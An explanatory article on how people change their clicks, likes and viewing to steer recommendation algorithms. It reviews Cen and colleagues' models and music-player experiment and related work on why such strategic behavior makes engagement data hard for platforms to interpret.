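# User strategization: how people adapt their behavior to steer recommendation algorithms

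## How recommenders learn from behavior and how users plan around it

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is software that chooses which songs, videos, posts or products a platform such as Spotify, TikTok or Amazon shows each person, based largely on what that person did with earlier recommendations. Many people know this, and some act on it. They "like" a mediocre song to get more from the same band, or open a friend's link in a private browser window so that it doesn't affect their feed. Researchers call this user strategization: changing one's engagement, based on one's beliefs about the algorithm, to get better recommendations later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) found it in a lab experiment with a custom-built music player. The finding matters because platforms treat engagement as evidence of taste.

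### From engagement to a guess about taste

A platform cannot observe a user's true preferences, meaning how much the user values each item. It can observe only engagement, which is what the user does with recommended content. Engagement consists of explicit feedback, such as likes, comments and shares, and implicit feedback, such as which items the user opened and the dwell time on each (how long the user stayed before moving on). The preferences that the platform infers from engagement are the user's revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this inference assumes that what people do shows what they want, and that platforms rely on it both to rank content and to compare two designs in a trial.

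Recommenders commonly infer preferences by giving every user and item a position in an abstract space and scoring how well they match. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) uses this scheme as its basic picture of a recommender. In a simplified example, each position is two numbers, and the score comes from multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. A listener at (0.9, 0.2) then scores 0.83 with a song at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.27 with a song at (0.1, 0.9). If the listener likes the second song anyway, the next round of training shifts the positions so that its score rises. The scores of nearby songs tend to rise too, so one like can lead to recommendations of many similar songs.

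Such a system can also fail people with unusual combinations of tastes. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) showed that when people who like one item tend to dislike another, the system may be unable to recommend both to the same person, whatever that person's own ratings. Some users may therefore be right to suspect that honest clicking will not get them what they want.

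Learning from engagement also relies on the exogeneity assumption, usually unstated, that a user's reaction depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) illustrate it with a skipped YouTube video in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. If behavior is exogenous, the user would have skipped that video whichever algorithm had served it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to taste. In another version of the paper, they note that the assumption is built into latent factor models, the family that includes the position-matching scheme, because these models make interest in an item depend only on features of the user and the item.

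Users' behavior can misrepresent their preferences when they try to steer a recommender. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a Spotify user likes a song that is a guilty pleasure but skips it, worried that any sign of interest will lead Spotify to recommend too many songs of the same kind. Spotify records the skip and infers that the user dislikes the song. The user's preferences haven't changed, and they would have let the song play if they had thought Spotify ignored skips.

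### Naive and strategic users

The 2024 paper formalizes this with a model adapted from the 2023 paper. A user and a platform interact for T rounds. In round t, the platform recommends an item Zₜ, and the user responds with a behavior Bₜ and receives a payoff U(Zₜ, Bₜ). A behavior can include several actions, such as listening for 50 seconds and clicking "like". The user believes that the platform uses an algorithm A to pick each item based on the history of items and behaviors.

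A naive user picks whatever is best at that moment:

> choose the behavior B that maximizes U(Zₜ, B)

A strategic user picks a whole policy, that is, a rule for responding to any item that might come up:

> choose the policy that maximizes the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T), where A picks each new item in response to the user's earlier behavior

Only the strategic rule includes A and T. When T is 1, the two rules are the same because there is no later round to plan for.

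Here, A is the algorithm the user believes the platform uses. The platform's actual algorithm affects what the user gets, but not what the user decides to do. In the 2023 version, Cen and colleagues assumed that the user knows the actual algorithm. They also had the user maximize a long-run payoff instead of a sum over T rounds, and penalized the effort of departing from naive behavior. Replacing knowledge with belief makes the model fit people who have only a hunch about how Instagram works, but the model treats that hunch as fixed and doesn't explain how people form it.

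Under the 2023 definition, a naive user chooses at random among behaviors that tie for best. If pressing "like" or "dislike" makes no difference to how much someone enjoys a song, a naive listener would press them at random. Real listeners don't, so either they get something from the press itself (it may save the song to a list, or just feel good) or they are already trying to steer the algorithm. Some strategization, in this broad sense, is therefore unsurprising. It causes trouble for a platform when people give up something they enjoy, or signal something untrue about an item, to influence later recommendations.

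### The cat video

Cen and colleagues describe an Instagram user who would enjoy a cat video but believes that showing interest will turn the rest of the feed into cat videos. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Watching and liking the video is worth 1 now, but the user believes it will fill every later slot with cat videos worth 0.3 each. Ignoring it is worth 0 now and keeps a mixed feed worth 0.5 per slot.

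| What the user does | What the user believes the algorithm tracks | Round 1 | Each later round | Total over 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watches and likes | Any engagement | 1 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Ignores | Any engagement | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Watches without liking | Likes only | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

A naive user watches the cat video because watching gives a payoff of 1 now and ignoring it gives 0. A strategic user who expects ten rounds ignores it, because that gives a total of 4.5 rather than 3.7. Ignoring the video gives up 1 in the first round and gains 0.2 in each later round, so the two options tie at T = 6, with 2.5 each. With fewer rounds, watching is better.

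In the third row, the user's tastes stay the same and only their belief about what the algorithm tracks changes. If only likes count, the user can watch the video without liking it and get both the 1 and the mixed feed. A user who thought the algorithm tracked dwell time might instead stop watching early. Two people with identical tastes can therefore leave quite different records of their behavior.

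Suppose the user who believes that only likes count is wrong, and the platform does respond to viewing. The user behaves as before, expecting 5.5, but gets 3.7, which is worse than if they had ignored the video. This is still strategizing, because the term describes what people try to do, whether or not it works.

The model simplifies by giving each item its own separate payoff, so the 0.3 has to mean that the average cat video is worse than this one. People usually complain of getting sick of more of the same, and to capture that, the payoff would have to depend on the sequence of items. Cen and colleagues leave out a taste for variety and name it as a natural extension.

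### Two testable predictions

An outsider cannot tell from a log whether a person who skipped a cat video dislikes cats or is planning ahead, because people's tastes and their beliefs about the algorithm are hidden and vary from person to person. But the two rules respond to different things, which can help an experimenter tell them apart.

If people's beliefs about the algorithm (A) change and everything else stays the same, naive users are predicted to behave as before, while strategic users may not. In the cat case, a strategic user who believes that any engagement counts ignores the video, but one who believes that only likes count watches it. The second prediction is that the length of the interaction (T) affects only strategic users, who watch the video when there are five rounds but hold back when there are ten.

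Cen and colleagues claim only that some pair of beliefs, and some pair of time horizons, will produce different behavior. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against strategization. In the cat case, for example, going from ten rounds to twenty changes nothing because the user is already holding back. A difference in behavior is much stronger evidence for strategization, provided that nothing else changed. People might adjust to a description of the algorithm just to be obliging, but that explanation is less likely if they also behave differently when future recommendations are at stake.

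### Neighboring phenomena

Strategization, in which users anticipate how the platform will react to their behavior, is easy to confuse with having inconsistent preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues study. Their example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while half hoping that the host will not refill it. In their model, an impulsive self keeps the user scrolling whenever an item appeals to it, and a reflective self decides whether to continue only when the item does not. The reflective self anticipates the user's own future impulses, not the platform's reaction.

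Strategic behavior and inconsistent preferences can occur separately. The cat-video user has consistent tastes and still strategizes, while the chip eater can be conflicted without ever thinking about what the host infers. The chip eater may even satisfy the exogeneity assumption by eating the same number of chips whoever is hosting. Engagement is then an inaccurate measure of what the person wants, but the error is the same under every algorithm, whereas a strategic user's engagement changes when the algorithm does. Both can also occur in the same person. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who keep separate accounts for different kinds of content may be strategizing to manage inconsistent preferences.

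Content creators also adapt to recommenders, changing what they make and how often they post so that the algorithm will show their work to other people. The user in the cat case instead wants the algorithm to get their own feed right, which the platform usually wants too.

Strategic classification, a line of work in machine learning, starts from situations like a loan application, where the applicant adjusts what the lender sees to get a yes, whether or not that is the correct answer. A later generalization covers people who want the correct decision, which is closer to recommendation. The remaining difference is that a loan model makes one prediction about an applicant, while a recommender makes many about a user, who knows that today's click becomes training data for tomorrow's feed.

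### Where the idea came from, and a dissent

The earliest research, through the 2010s, documented social media users' "folk theories", their own explanations for why a feed looks as it does. In later surveys and interviews, people reported trying to influence their feeds, and tutorials appeared on how to "train" them. Formal models came next. The 2023 paper by Cen and colleagues grew out of a 2022 workshop paper. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) combined a different model with a survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% of whom said they act to shape their future feed.

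In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a position paper from Google Research published the same year, Boutilier and colleagues discuss users briefly and predict that they will mostly behave non-strategically, choosing the item they like best from those shown, with some noise. They expect creators and vendors to do most of the strategizing.

The disagreement is partly about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues use the word in the game theorist's sense, for actions that anticipate what other agents will do. They describe a listener who selects a song they don't much like to get better ones by the same artist. They class this as mere planning if the listener believes the recommender follows a fixed rule or acts in the listener's interest. If the listener thought the platform was pushing content regardless of what they wanted, and acted to prevent it, the behavior might count as strategic.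 Both listeners are strategizing under the 2024 paper's definition.

The remaining disagreement is about how much users strategize, and Boutilier and colleagues offer reasons but no data. One reason is bounded rationality, since users will rarely work out the equilibrium of a whole system of users, creators and advertisers. That is surely true, but the cat-video user needs only one step of reasoning: "If I like this, I'll get more of it." Effort does matter at the margin. If the effort of holding back lowers that user's utility by 0.4, the break-even point moves from six rounds to eight. This should reduce strategizing more among casual users than among people who open the app every day.

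They also expect that users who strategize will often do so "cooperatively", to help a favorite artist or news outlet. Such behavior may be less harmful, but it could still be common. Their last reason is that richer two-way communication, with users stating preferences and platforms explaining recommendations, will build trust and make manipulation less worth the effort. The cat example supports this. If users have a button that reliably means "no more of these", they can watch the video, press the button and get 5.5 without pretending. But this is a forecast about better-designed platforms. On the 2024 music player, which had only the usual buttons, people changed their behavior depending on both what they heard about the algorithm and whether they expected recommendations at the end.

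## The music player experiment

To test the two predictions, Cen and colleagues built a music player resembling Spotify or Pandora and varied what they told people about it. They recruited 750 people from an online panel and analyzed 657. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed at least two attention checks, and 15 whose behavior was more than four standard deviations from the average. Excluding people for extreme behavior could bias the results, because the instructions may have caused that behavior, but those 15 are only about 2% of the sample.

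The 2024 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation accepted the study (SIGecom, *EC 2024 Accepted Papers*, 2024). As of December 2025, Cen listed a plan to submit the paper to *Management Science* but no journal version.

### Same songs, different instructions

Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to any point in it. The songs came from a bank of 196 that the researchers bought from the iTunes "Top Songs" lists for 16 genres. The player picked songs at random, so nothing a participant did affected which song came next.

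The experiment needed random songs because personalized ones would have confounded the comparison between groups. Suppose one group is told that likes count and so presses "like" more often. A working recommender would soon play that group more of what it likes, which could lead to still more likes. The researchers could not have separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the songs. With random songs, every group hears the same mix on average, and under the exogeneity assumption every group should behave the same way. The drawback is that participants never saw the player respond to them, so the experiment, like the model, leaves out how people form their beliefs about an algorithm.

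Before the first session, each participant read one of two descriptions of the study, chosen at random. In one, the researchers said they were testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn the participant's preferences and, at the end, recommend songs for feedback. In the other, they said they wanted to learn what music the general population likes and would finish with a short survey. This difference between the descriptions, called the Incentive condition, represents the time horizon T in the model, since only people who expect recommendations have a later stage to plan for. The researchers showed those people three recommendations, as promised, but did not analyze the feedback.

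The first session was a warm-up, in which the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, they randomly assigned each participant to one of three Information conditions. They told the Likes group that the algorithm would now weigh likes and dislikes more heavily than it had during the warm-up, and told the Dwell group the same about dwell time. They told the Control group nothing about the algorithm and again asked them to behave as usual. Crossing the three Information conditions with the two Incentive conditions gave six groups.

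### What changed

The researchers preregistered five outcomes, committing to them publicly in advance. A "fast skip" is leaving a song within its first five seconds. "Dashboard clicks" are clicks to pause, go back or jump within a song. The table gives differences in the second session, with standard errors in parentheses. A standard error measures how far chance would typically move an estimate. Researchers usually look for an effect of at least two standard errors, and a larger one when they test several outcomes at once.

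| Outcome | Likes group vs. Control group | Dwell group vs. Control group | Expecting recommendations vs. not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 (0.7) | −3.0 (0.7) | +3.6 (0.7) |
| Fast skips | No significant difference | No significant difference | +3.0 (0.97) |
| Dashboard clicks | No significant difference | No significant difference | +6.9 (2.6) |
| Average dwell time | No significant difference | No significant difference | Shorter (p = .006) |
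| Variation in dwell time | Smaller (p = .06) | Larger (p = .06) | Smaller (p < .001) |

The Likes group rated (liked or disliked) 11.7 songs on average, 1.8 times as many as the Dwell group's 6.4, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The information also affected how many people hardly used the buttons. In the Likes group, 4% of participants rated at most one song, compared with 15% of the Control group and 23% of the Dwell group.

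The fall in the Dwell group is more informative than the rise in the Likes group, because the Dwell instructions didn't mention likes. Participants apparently inferred that the buttons now mattered less. The fall also suggests that people in the Control group, who were behaving as they would on Spotify, pressed the buttons partly because they assumed Spotify uses them to make recommendations.

Average dwell time did not differ clearly between the Information groups. But a strategic listener in the Dwell group wouldn't necessarily listen longer overall. They would stay with songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which would make their dwell times more varied. Dwell times did vary more in the Dwell group, but the difference was not significant at the usual p = .05 threshold after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

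People who expected recommendations were more active on every measure of activity and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. The researchers interpret this as people sifting through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, instead of enjoying any one song for longer. According to the abstract for an October 2025 talk by Jenny Allen, one of the researchers, this group gave explicit feedback "6.9 times more". But in the paper, 6.9 is the number of extra dashboard clicks, a measure that excludes likes and dislikes.

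These five differences are not independent evidence, because each session lasted five minutes, so anyone who left songs sooner heard more of them and had more chances to press a button. The researchers also analyzed the share of songs that each person rated. That share differed between the Information groups about as clearly as the raw counts did, but the estimated difference between the Incentive groups was no larger than its standard error. Much of the rise in likes may therefore come from people getting through more songs. This makes the Incentive result narrower than the table suggests, although hurrying through songs is still a change in behavior and a plausible way to train a recommender.

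About 15% of participants rated at most one song, whether or not they expected recommendations. But 17% of participants who expected recommendations rated more than 20 songs, compared with 6% of those who didn't.

### Age and Spotify use

The researchers had planned to analyze participants under 25 and TikTok users separately, expecting both groups to strategize more. But only 72 participants were under 25, and the survey left out the TikTok question by mistake, so they instead split the sample at age 35 and by use of music services like Spotify.

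Both age groups rated more songs when they expected recommendations. Younger participants also made 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants, a significant difference (p = .03). Older participants had larger increases in ratings (4.4 against 2.7) and dashboard clicks (12.6 against 2.7), but those differences could be due to chance.

People who used music services more than once a week responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations. They rated 4.7 more songs and made 9.8 more dashboard clicks, compared with 1.5 more songs and 0.1 more clicks among infrequent users. Only the difference in ratings was significant, partly because the sample had just 200 infrequent users. The pattern fits the model, since people who listen a lot have more to gain from good recommendations. It would also appear if people who care about music put more effort into a study about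 their own taste.

### Were participants obliging the researchers?

Participants in any experiment may guess what the researchers hope to see and provide it. Such demand effects are an obvious worry here, because people who are told that likes count may press "like" to be helpful. The researchers offer three replies.

The Incentive condition is unlikely to create a demand effect. Each participant saw only one description of the study, so they could hardly guess what the comparison was, and neither description revealed which behaviors the algorithm tracked. Yet all five outcomes differed, and activity rose even in the Control group, where people had no information about what counted. But the two descriptions differed in more than the time horizon. One was about the participant's own taste and the other about the general population's, and people may try harder when a study is about them.

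The researchers also point to changes in behavior that the instructions didn't mention. The fall in likes in the Dwell group is solid evidence of this. The change in dwell-time variation in the Likes group is weaker evidence. They call it significant when discussing demand effects, but in their results section they report p = .06 after correction. In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues also cited a difference in dashboard clicks between the Information groups. But those clicks included presses of the like and dislike buttons, and without those presses the difference was no longer significant.

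Finally, they reply that younger and older participants responded differently, which a demand effect would not explain. This is weak evidence, because of the nine age comparisons in the paper's main tables, only the one for fast skips was significant, and one significant result in nine could easily arise by chance. Younger and older participants might also have tried to help the researchers in different ways.

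### The missing interaction

The two conditions did not reinforce each other, which is a harder problem for the strategic account. In the model, people who expect no later recommendations have no reason to care what the algorithm tracks, so information about what it tracks should change the behavior only of people who expect recommendations.

The paper's regression estimates imply that people responded similarly whether or not they expected recommendations. The Likes group rated about 1.3 times as many songs as the Control group among people who expected recommendations, and about 1.4 times as many among people who expected none. The Dwell group rated about 30% fewer songs than the Control group in both cases. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderately stronger response among people who expected recommendations, but they are about four standard errors away from what they would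 be if only those people had responded.

The researchers call the result surprising and suggest that participants brought beliefs from real platforms. If most people think that likes are the best way to influence a recommender, they will press "like" more when recommendations are at stake, whatever a study's instructions say about dwell time. This could explain why the promise raised likes by a similar proportion in every Information group, but not why people with nothing to gain responded to the information at all. The researchers can attribute that response to habit, since someone who always plans ahead on Spotify may do so in a study without considering whether it will help.

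If habit were the reason, people who often use music services should have responded more to the information than people who rarely do, but they didn't consistently do so. In the Dwell group, infrequent users rated 4.9 fewer songs and frequent users 2.3 fewer. The comparison doesn't support the habit explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either, because someone who rarely opens Spotify may have picked up the same habits on TikTok or YouTube.

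People might also behave this way without planning. They may cooperate with whatever the researchers say they are measuring, rating more songs when likes count and not bothering when dwell time does. They may also put in more effort when the study is about their own taste. These two effects would be independent of each other, as they are in the data, so this explanation accounts for that pattern at least as well as the strategic one.

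The songs were random, but the groups still behaved differently, so people's engagement clearly depended on what they believed about the algorithm. This contradicts the exogeneity assumption in this setting. The experiment gives weaker support to the other part of the theory, that people were acting to improve their later recommendations.

### From the lab to people's own accounts

The setting was also unlike a real platform. Spotify doesn't announce before a session that it will focus more on likes; users have to form their own ideas about the algorithm over months. Music is also a low-stakes choice, and the researchers say the results may not carry over to news or job platforms. They expect strategizing to be more common on TikTok, where users are more aware of the algorithm, but they didn't test this. Because they compared group averages, they can't tell how many participants strategized.

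A survey at the end of the study partly fills these gaps. In it, 53% of participants said they had "probably" or "definitely" changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. This share was 23 percentage points higher in the Likes condition and 16 points higher in the Dwell condition. Some people who had been given no information and promised no recommendations also reported a change, perhaps because they were getting used to the player.

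In the earlier draft, 60% of people who expected recommendations reported a change, compared with 41% of the others. But in the revised paper, people who expected recommendations were slightly less likely to report one. The draft's figures match what the revised regression implies for people with and without information about the algorithm, so the draft probably mislabeled the groups.

The researchers then asked participants an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it outside the study. By the researchers' count, 47% of participants clearly strategize on their own platforms, 28% do not, and 25% gave unclear answers.

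The 47% figure is unreliable. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation was 19 points, so a single session could easily have produced 30% or 65%. When Cen and colleagues sorted the answers by hand for the earlier draft, they found that 20% of people clearly strategized, 42% did not and 38% were unclear. The 20% is a safer figure for clear cases. The answers were hard to sort partly because a person who presses "like" to show approval might be acting naively or strategically. The question also gave two examples of strategizing, which may have prompted some people to agree.

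The answers are more useful for showing why people strategize. Some don't want a recommender to pigeonhole them, because, as one put it, "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow." One YouTube user described liking things they disliked, disliking things they liked, and leaving videos playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable. Others want to help the algorithm, so they let a playlist run for a day or two to get more of a genre, or quickly click away from things that don't interest them to keep it from counting lingering as interest. People also try to keep others from influencing their recommendations, for example by limiting what a friend with different taste can search for on their phone. A few search for a product on Google to see ads for it.

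During the experiment itself, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands: "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." This fits the model, in which users give a false signal about one song to get better songs later, and a wish to please the researchers doesn't explain it. Another participant gave a similar account of a Blink-182 song. These two accounts don't show how common the behavior was, but they show that at least some participants were planning ahead.

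Self-reports may also miss part of the behavior. Among participants who did not report changing how they interacted with songs, those in the Likes group rated 2.1 more songs than the Control group, and those in the Dwell group rated 3.4 fewer. These differences were statistically indistinguishable from those among participants who reported a change. The researchers suggest that people may strategize without being aware of it. Participants may just as well have followed the instructions without thinking of it as a change.

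## Why strategic behavior makes engagement data unreliable

Before changing how it ranks videos, a platform can use its existing logs to estimate how often people would click under the new ranking. Using data gathered under one algorithm to predict what would happen under another is called counterfactual prediction. It relies on the exogeneity assumption, because it treats a past click as a sign of how the person would respond to the same video under any algorithm. Cen and colleagues (2023) study how strategic users affect these predictions.

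### The platform moves first

In Cen and colleagues' model, the platform first commits to an algorithm and a finite set of user models. Each user model represents one kind of person and gives the probability of each response to each item. The user knows all this and chooses a strategy accordingly. Cen and colleagues call full knowledge a strong assumption, but they expect the problems to be worse when users misunderstand the algorithm.

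As in the 2024 model, the two sides interact in rounds, but here the platform receives a payoff too. After each response, it updates the weight it gives each user model by Bayes' rule:

> new weight of a model = old weight × the probability the model gave to what the user just did, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

The algorithm chooses the next item using the weights it assigns to different models of the user. Over many rounds, the weight shifts to the models that best fit the user's behavior, even if none fits it well. A strategic user predicts the feed each strategy would eventually produce and picks the strategy with the best feed, allowing for the effort involved. If a strategy could lead to several feeds, the user judges it by the worst of them.

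This user cares only about the eventual feed, so they would still have an incentive to strategize even if the platform waited longer before using new data. Delay would work only on users who care less about later rounds than earlier ones.

### Ten horror films and ten comedies

Cen and colleagues illustrate the model with a platform that sorts its films into two genres. They prove their results in general terms, so the figures below are our own illustration.

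The platform has ten horror films and ten comedies. The user likes eight of the horror films and six of the comedies. Clicking a film is worth 1 to the user if they like it and -1 if they don't, and ignoring it is worth 0. Any click is worth 1 to the platform. The platform has three user models: a horror fan who clicks 80% of horror films and no comedies, a comedy fan who clicks 80% of comedies and no horror films, and an omnivore who clicks 80% of both. It picks 10% of its recommendations at random from all twenty films, and the rest in proportion to how likely the user seems to click.

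A naive user clicks all 14 films they like. The first click on a comedy rules out the horror-fan model, which assigned that click zero probability, and the first click on a horror film rules out the comedy-fan model. This leaves the omnivore model, so the platform recommends every film equally often and gets a click 70% of the time, because the user likes 14 of the 20 films.

A strategic user clicks only the eight liked horror films. The horror-fan model gives an ignored comedy a probability of 1 and the omnivore model gives it 0.2, so each ignored comedy multiplies the odds in favor of the horror fan by 5, and three multiply them by 125. The feed becomes 95% horror, and the user's click rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 8/20 = 0.76. In 3% of rounds the user passes up a comedy they would have enjoyed, but the better feed more than makes up for it. The platform gains too, and because its own forecast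 of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 is exactly right, it has no sign that anything is wrong.

The platform then considers a filter for toxic content, which happens to flag the eight horror films the user likes and the four comedies the user dislikes. With the filter on, the platform would almost never show those twelve films, leaving two horror films the user dislikes and six comedies the user likes. The platform still believes the user is a horror fan, so it expects to show the two horror films 86% of the time and get a click 80% of those times, for a rate of 0.69. The filter therefore appears to reduce engagement. But a strategic user who knew about the filter would click only comedies. The platform would then conclude that the user is a comedy fan, show the six comedies 98% of the time, and get a click each time.

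| User | Current algorithm: forecast | Current algorithm: actual | With the filter: forecast | With the filter: actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Strategic | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The naive user's row shows that crude user models cause errors even without strategic behavior. But the error is much larger for the strategic user under the filter, and it leads the platform to reject a change that would have raised its click rate.

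This example is designed to make the forecast fail, since the filter removes exactly the films this user's strategy depends on. If the filter only halved the weight of those twelve films, the forecast would be 0.75 and the true rate 0.72, a small error in the right direction. The 0.98 figure also assumes that the platform starts learning afresh after the change, because under strict Bayesian updating the old horror clicks would have permanently ruled out the comedy-fan model.

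### How general the problem is

Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behavior cannot lower the platform's payoff when the user's and platform's interests are sufficiently aligned and the platform keeps its algorithm and user models fixed. The film example meets this condition. A naive user clicks only films they like, so their payoff equals the platform's click count. A strategic user's payoff is at least as high, and their click count is at least as high as their payoff, because each click adds 1 to the count and at most 1 to the payoff.

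The platform's forecasts can be badly wrong when it considers a different algorithm, even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the user models are detailed enough to describe nearly any behavior. When two strategies are almost equally good for the user, a slight change to the algorithm can make the user switch from one to the other. If the platform earns much more from one of them, its payoff changes sharply.

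The theorem shows that such an error occurs for some user and some new algorithm, but not how common these cases are. The guaranteed size of the error is, up to an arbitrarily small amount, √(ζ² − 4(β − α)), where ζ is the widest gap between the payoffs the platform could predict under the new algorithm, and α and β are lower and upper bounds on the variance of its payoff across all feeds and user strategies. If the variance hardly changes, the error can be nearly as large as ζ. But for a platform that earns 1 per click, the variance ranges from 0, for a user who clicks everything, to 0.25, for one who clicks half the time. Then 4(β − α) is at least 1 and ζ is at most 1, so the theorem does not guarantee any error. For clicks, the evidence is the film example, where the filter is a drastic change.

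Adding user models can also backfire, even in settings where it would never hurt the platform if users didn't change their behavior. A strategic user relies on the platform misreading them in a way that helps them, as when the film viewer passes for a horror fan. A new model might fit those selective clicks better but lead to a worse feed. The user would then have to distort their behavior further or give up, and the platform could lose clicks. This too is a proof that such cases exist. In the film example, though, the platform would do better by modeling each film separately, because a naive user would get mostly films they like, click 97% of the time, and have nothing to gain from strategizing.

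Naive users don't cause these problems because they behave the same way under every algorithm. A platform can forecast their clicks under a new algorithm as accurately as it likes if its user models are fine-grained enough and the new algorithm treats similar users similarly. A platform may therefore want users to behave naively, even if strategic behavior brings it more clicks today.

### When more likes mean less satisfaction

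Instead of forecasting how users will respond to a new algorithm, a platform can run an A/B test, giving the algorithm to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. The test measures real behavior, but the platform still has to interpret it. In the 2024 paper, Cen and colleagues describe a test in which people engage more under the new algorithm. These people may like its recommendations less and be pressing "like" more often to push it toward something else, so the platform could be wrong to draw the usual conclusion that they prefer the new recommendations.

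Cen and colleagues offer this as a possibility and give no example from a real platform. The music player experiment makes it plausible, because different descriptions of the algorithm were enough to change how many songs people rated. But people who don't notice that the algorithm has changed have no reason to respond differently to the same song.

Like counts can mislead even then. If listeners "like" mediocre songs by their favorite bands to get more from those bands, an algorithm can collect more likes by playing more mediocre songs. Short tests can mislead too. In the film example, a user who hadn't yet noticed the filter would keep clicking only the horror films they like, which have almost disappeared. A short test would show clicks collapsing, although the click rate could eventually reach 0.98.

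### Why minority users exaggerate

The 2023 game has a single user, but real platforms pool data from many people, so one person's steering can affect what others see. Haupt and colleagues model this as a signaling game, in which users know their own tastes and the platform has to infer them from behavior. The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. During a "cold start", it shows each new user a random mix of content types, and the user decides how much of each to watch. It then uses the rule to recommend one type. The platform and the user have the same goal, but the platform assumes that viewing reflects the user's true tastes.

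In the main example, a majority and a minority both enjoy mainstream content, and each group also has its own type of content that the other dislikes. Users care twice as much about later recommendations as about the cold start. Majority users watch what they like, while minority users watch everything of their own type, including videos they don't enjoy, and skip mainstream videos they would enjoy.

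Minority users exaggerate their preferences because the platform can tell them from the majority only by differences in what they watch. Watching mainstream videos makes a minority user look like part of the majority. Since the videos shown during the cold start are random, minority users may see few of their own type, so they have reason to watch every one that appears.

The example doesn't quite support both distortions, watching minority videos and skipping mainstream ones. Under the platform's stated rule, a user who has watched no mainstream or majority content gets minority content anyway, and so has no reason to sit through minority videos they dislike. If the platform treated a blank record as a sign of a majority user, watching those videos would help them, but skipping mainstream ones would not. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example. It shows that some users will distort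 their viewing if they care enough about the future, as long as the platform serves at least two types of content, no user is indifferent between them, and every user likes some but not all of each type.

Haupt and colleagues also prove, for two groups, that each user would do at least as well if the others in their group watched honestly. Exaggeration leads the platform to overestimate how distinctive the group's tastes are. Strategizing can therefore do harm here even though users and the platform want the same thing. A strategic user can always go back to naive behavior if it works better, but cannot stop others from exaggerating.

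Some answers in Haupt and colleagues' TikTok survey fit their model. One respondent watches videos in the "correct" categories to the end, even without being interested, and skips those in the "wrong" ones. Others hide real interests. One has an "acute interest in religion" but prefers to pursue it somewhere less frivolous than TikTok, so their TikTok engagement would reveal little of that interest. These answers illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers used the survey to choose the model's assumptions.

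### Training other systems

People also change their behavior when they train AI systems that don't make recommendations. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI, and some were told that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

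According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, those participants held out for fairer splits even when it cost them money, and whether or not they could benefit directly from the trained AI. The stakes were $1 to $6, and each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants kept up the new behavior when they played again, after the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train an AI.

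These results make it less surprising that people in the music player experiment responded to information about the algorithm even when they expected no recommendations. But the participants in the ultimatum game may not have been planning ahead. Treiman and colleagues didn't ask about motives, and Kool said the task may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Such data would mislead a developer who wants to predict how people normally bargain, but a developer who wants an AI to make offers that people consider fair might prefer them.

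### What "corrupted" can mean

Cen and colleagues write in the 2023 paper that strategizing corrupts a platform's data. This could mean that strategic engagement reveals less about taste than naive engagement does. The music player experiment doesn't show that, because it didn't measure how much people enjoyed the songs. People who had heard that likes matter rated more songs, but their ratings may have matched their taste better or worse than other people's ratings did.

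Strategic behavior can arguably make engagement data better. Someone who rarely presses "like" tells the platform little about their preferences, while someone who knows that likes affect recommendations may use them carefully. Haupt and colleagues go further and argue that platforms can use explicit feedback without accounting for strategizing, because people don't have to give up content they enjoy to send it. But this also makes explicit feedback easy to fake. Boutilier and colleagues note that people may answer even direct questions about their preferences inaccurately to influence what they see later. The listeners who gave Blink-182 a thumbs-up wanted similar music, while the YouTube user who liked things they disliked wanted to stay unpredictable. A platform that records only the like can't distinguish between these motives.

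The reliability of engagement data also depends on what the platform is trying to learn. The Spotify user who skips a guilty pleasure gives false information about the song but true information about the feed they want, which may be more useful. Lerman argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) that engagement data mostly capture fast, reactive behavior, which is easier to predict than considered judgment and can diverge from it. If so, people who think about what a click will lead to may make the data reflect their considered judgment somewhat better.

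Data from strategic users can be more informative than data from naive users, but its meaning depends on the algorithm those users are responding to. Random noise averages out as a platform collects more data. A constant bias doesn't, but a platform could measure it, for example by asking people what they value, and apply the same correction under a new algorithm. When users are strategic, that correction may stop working when the algorithm changes.

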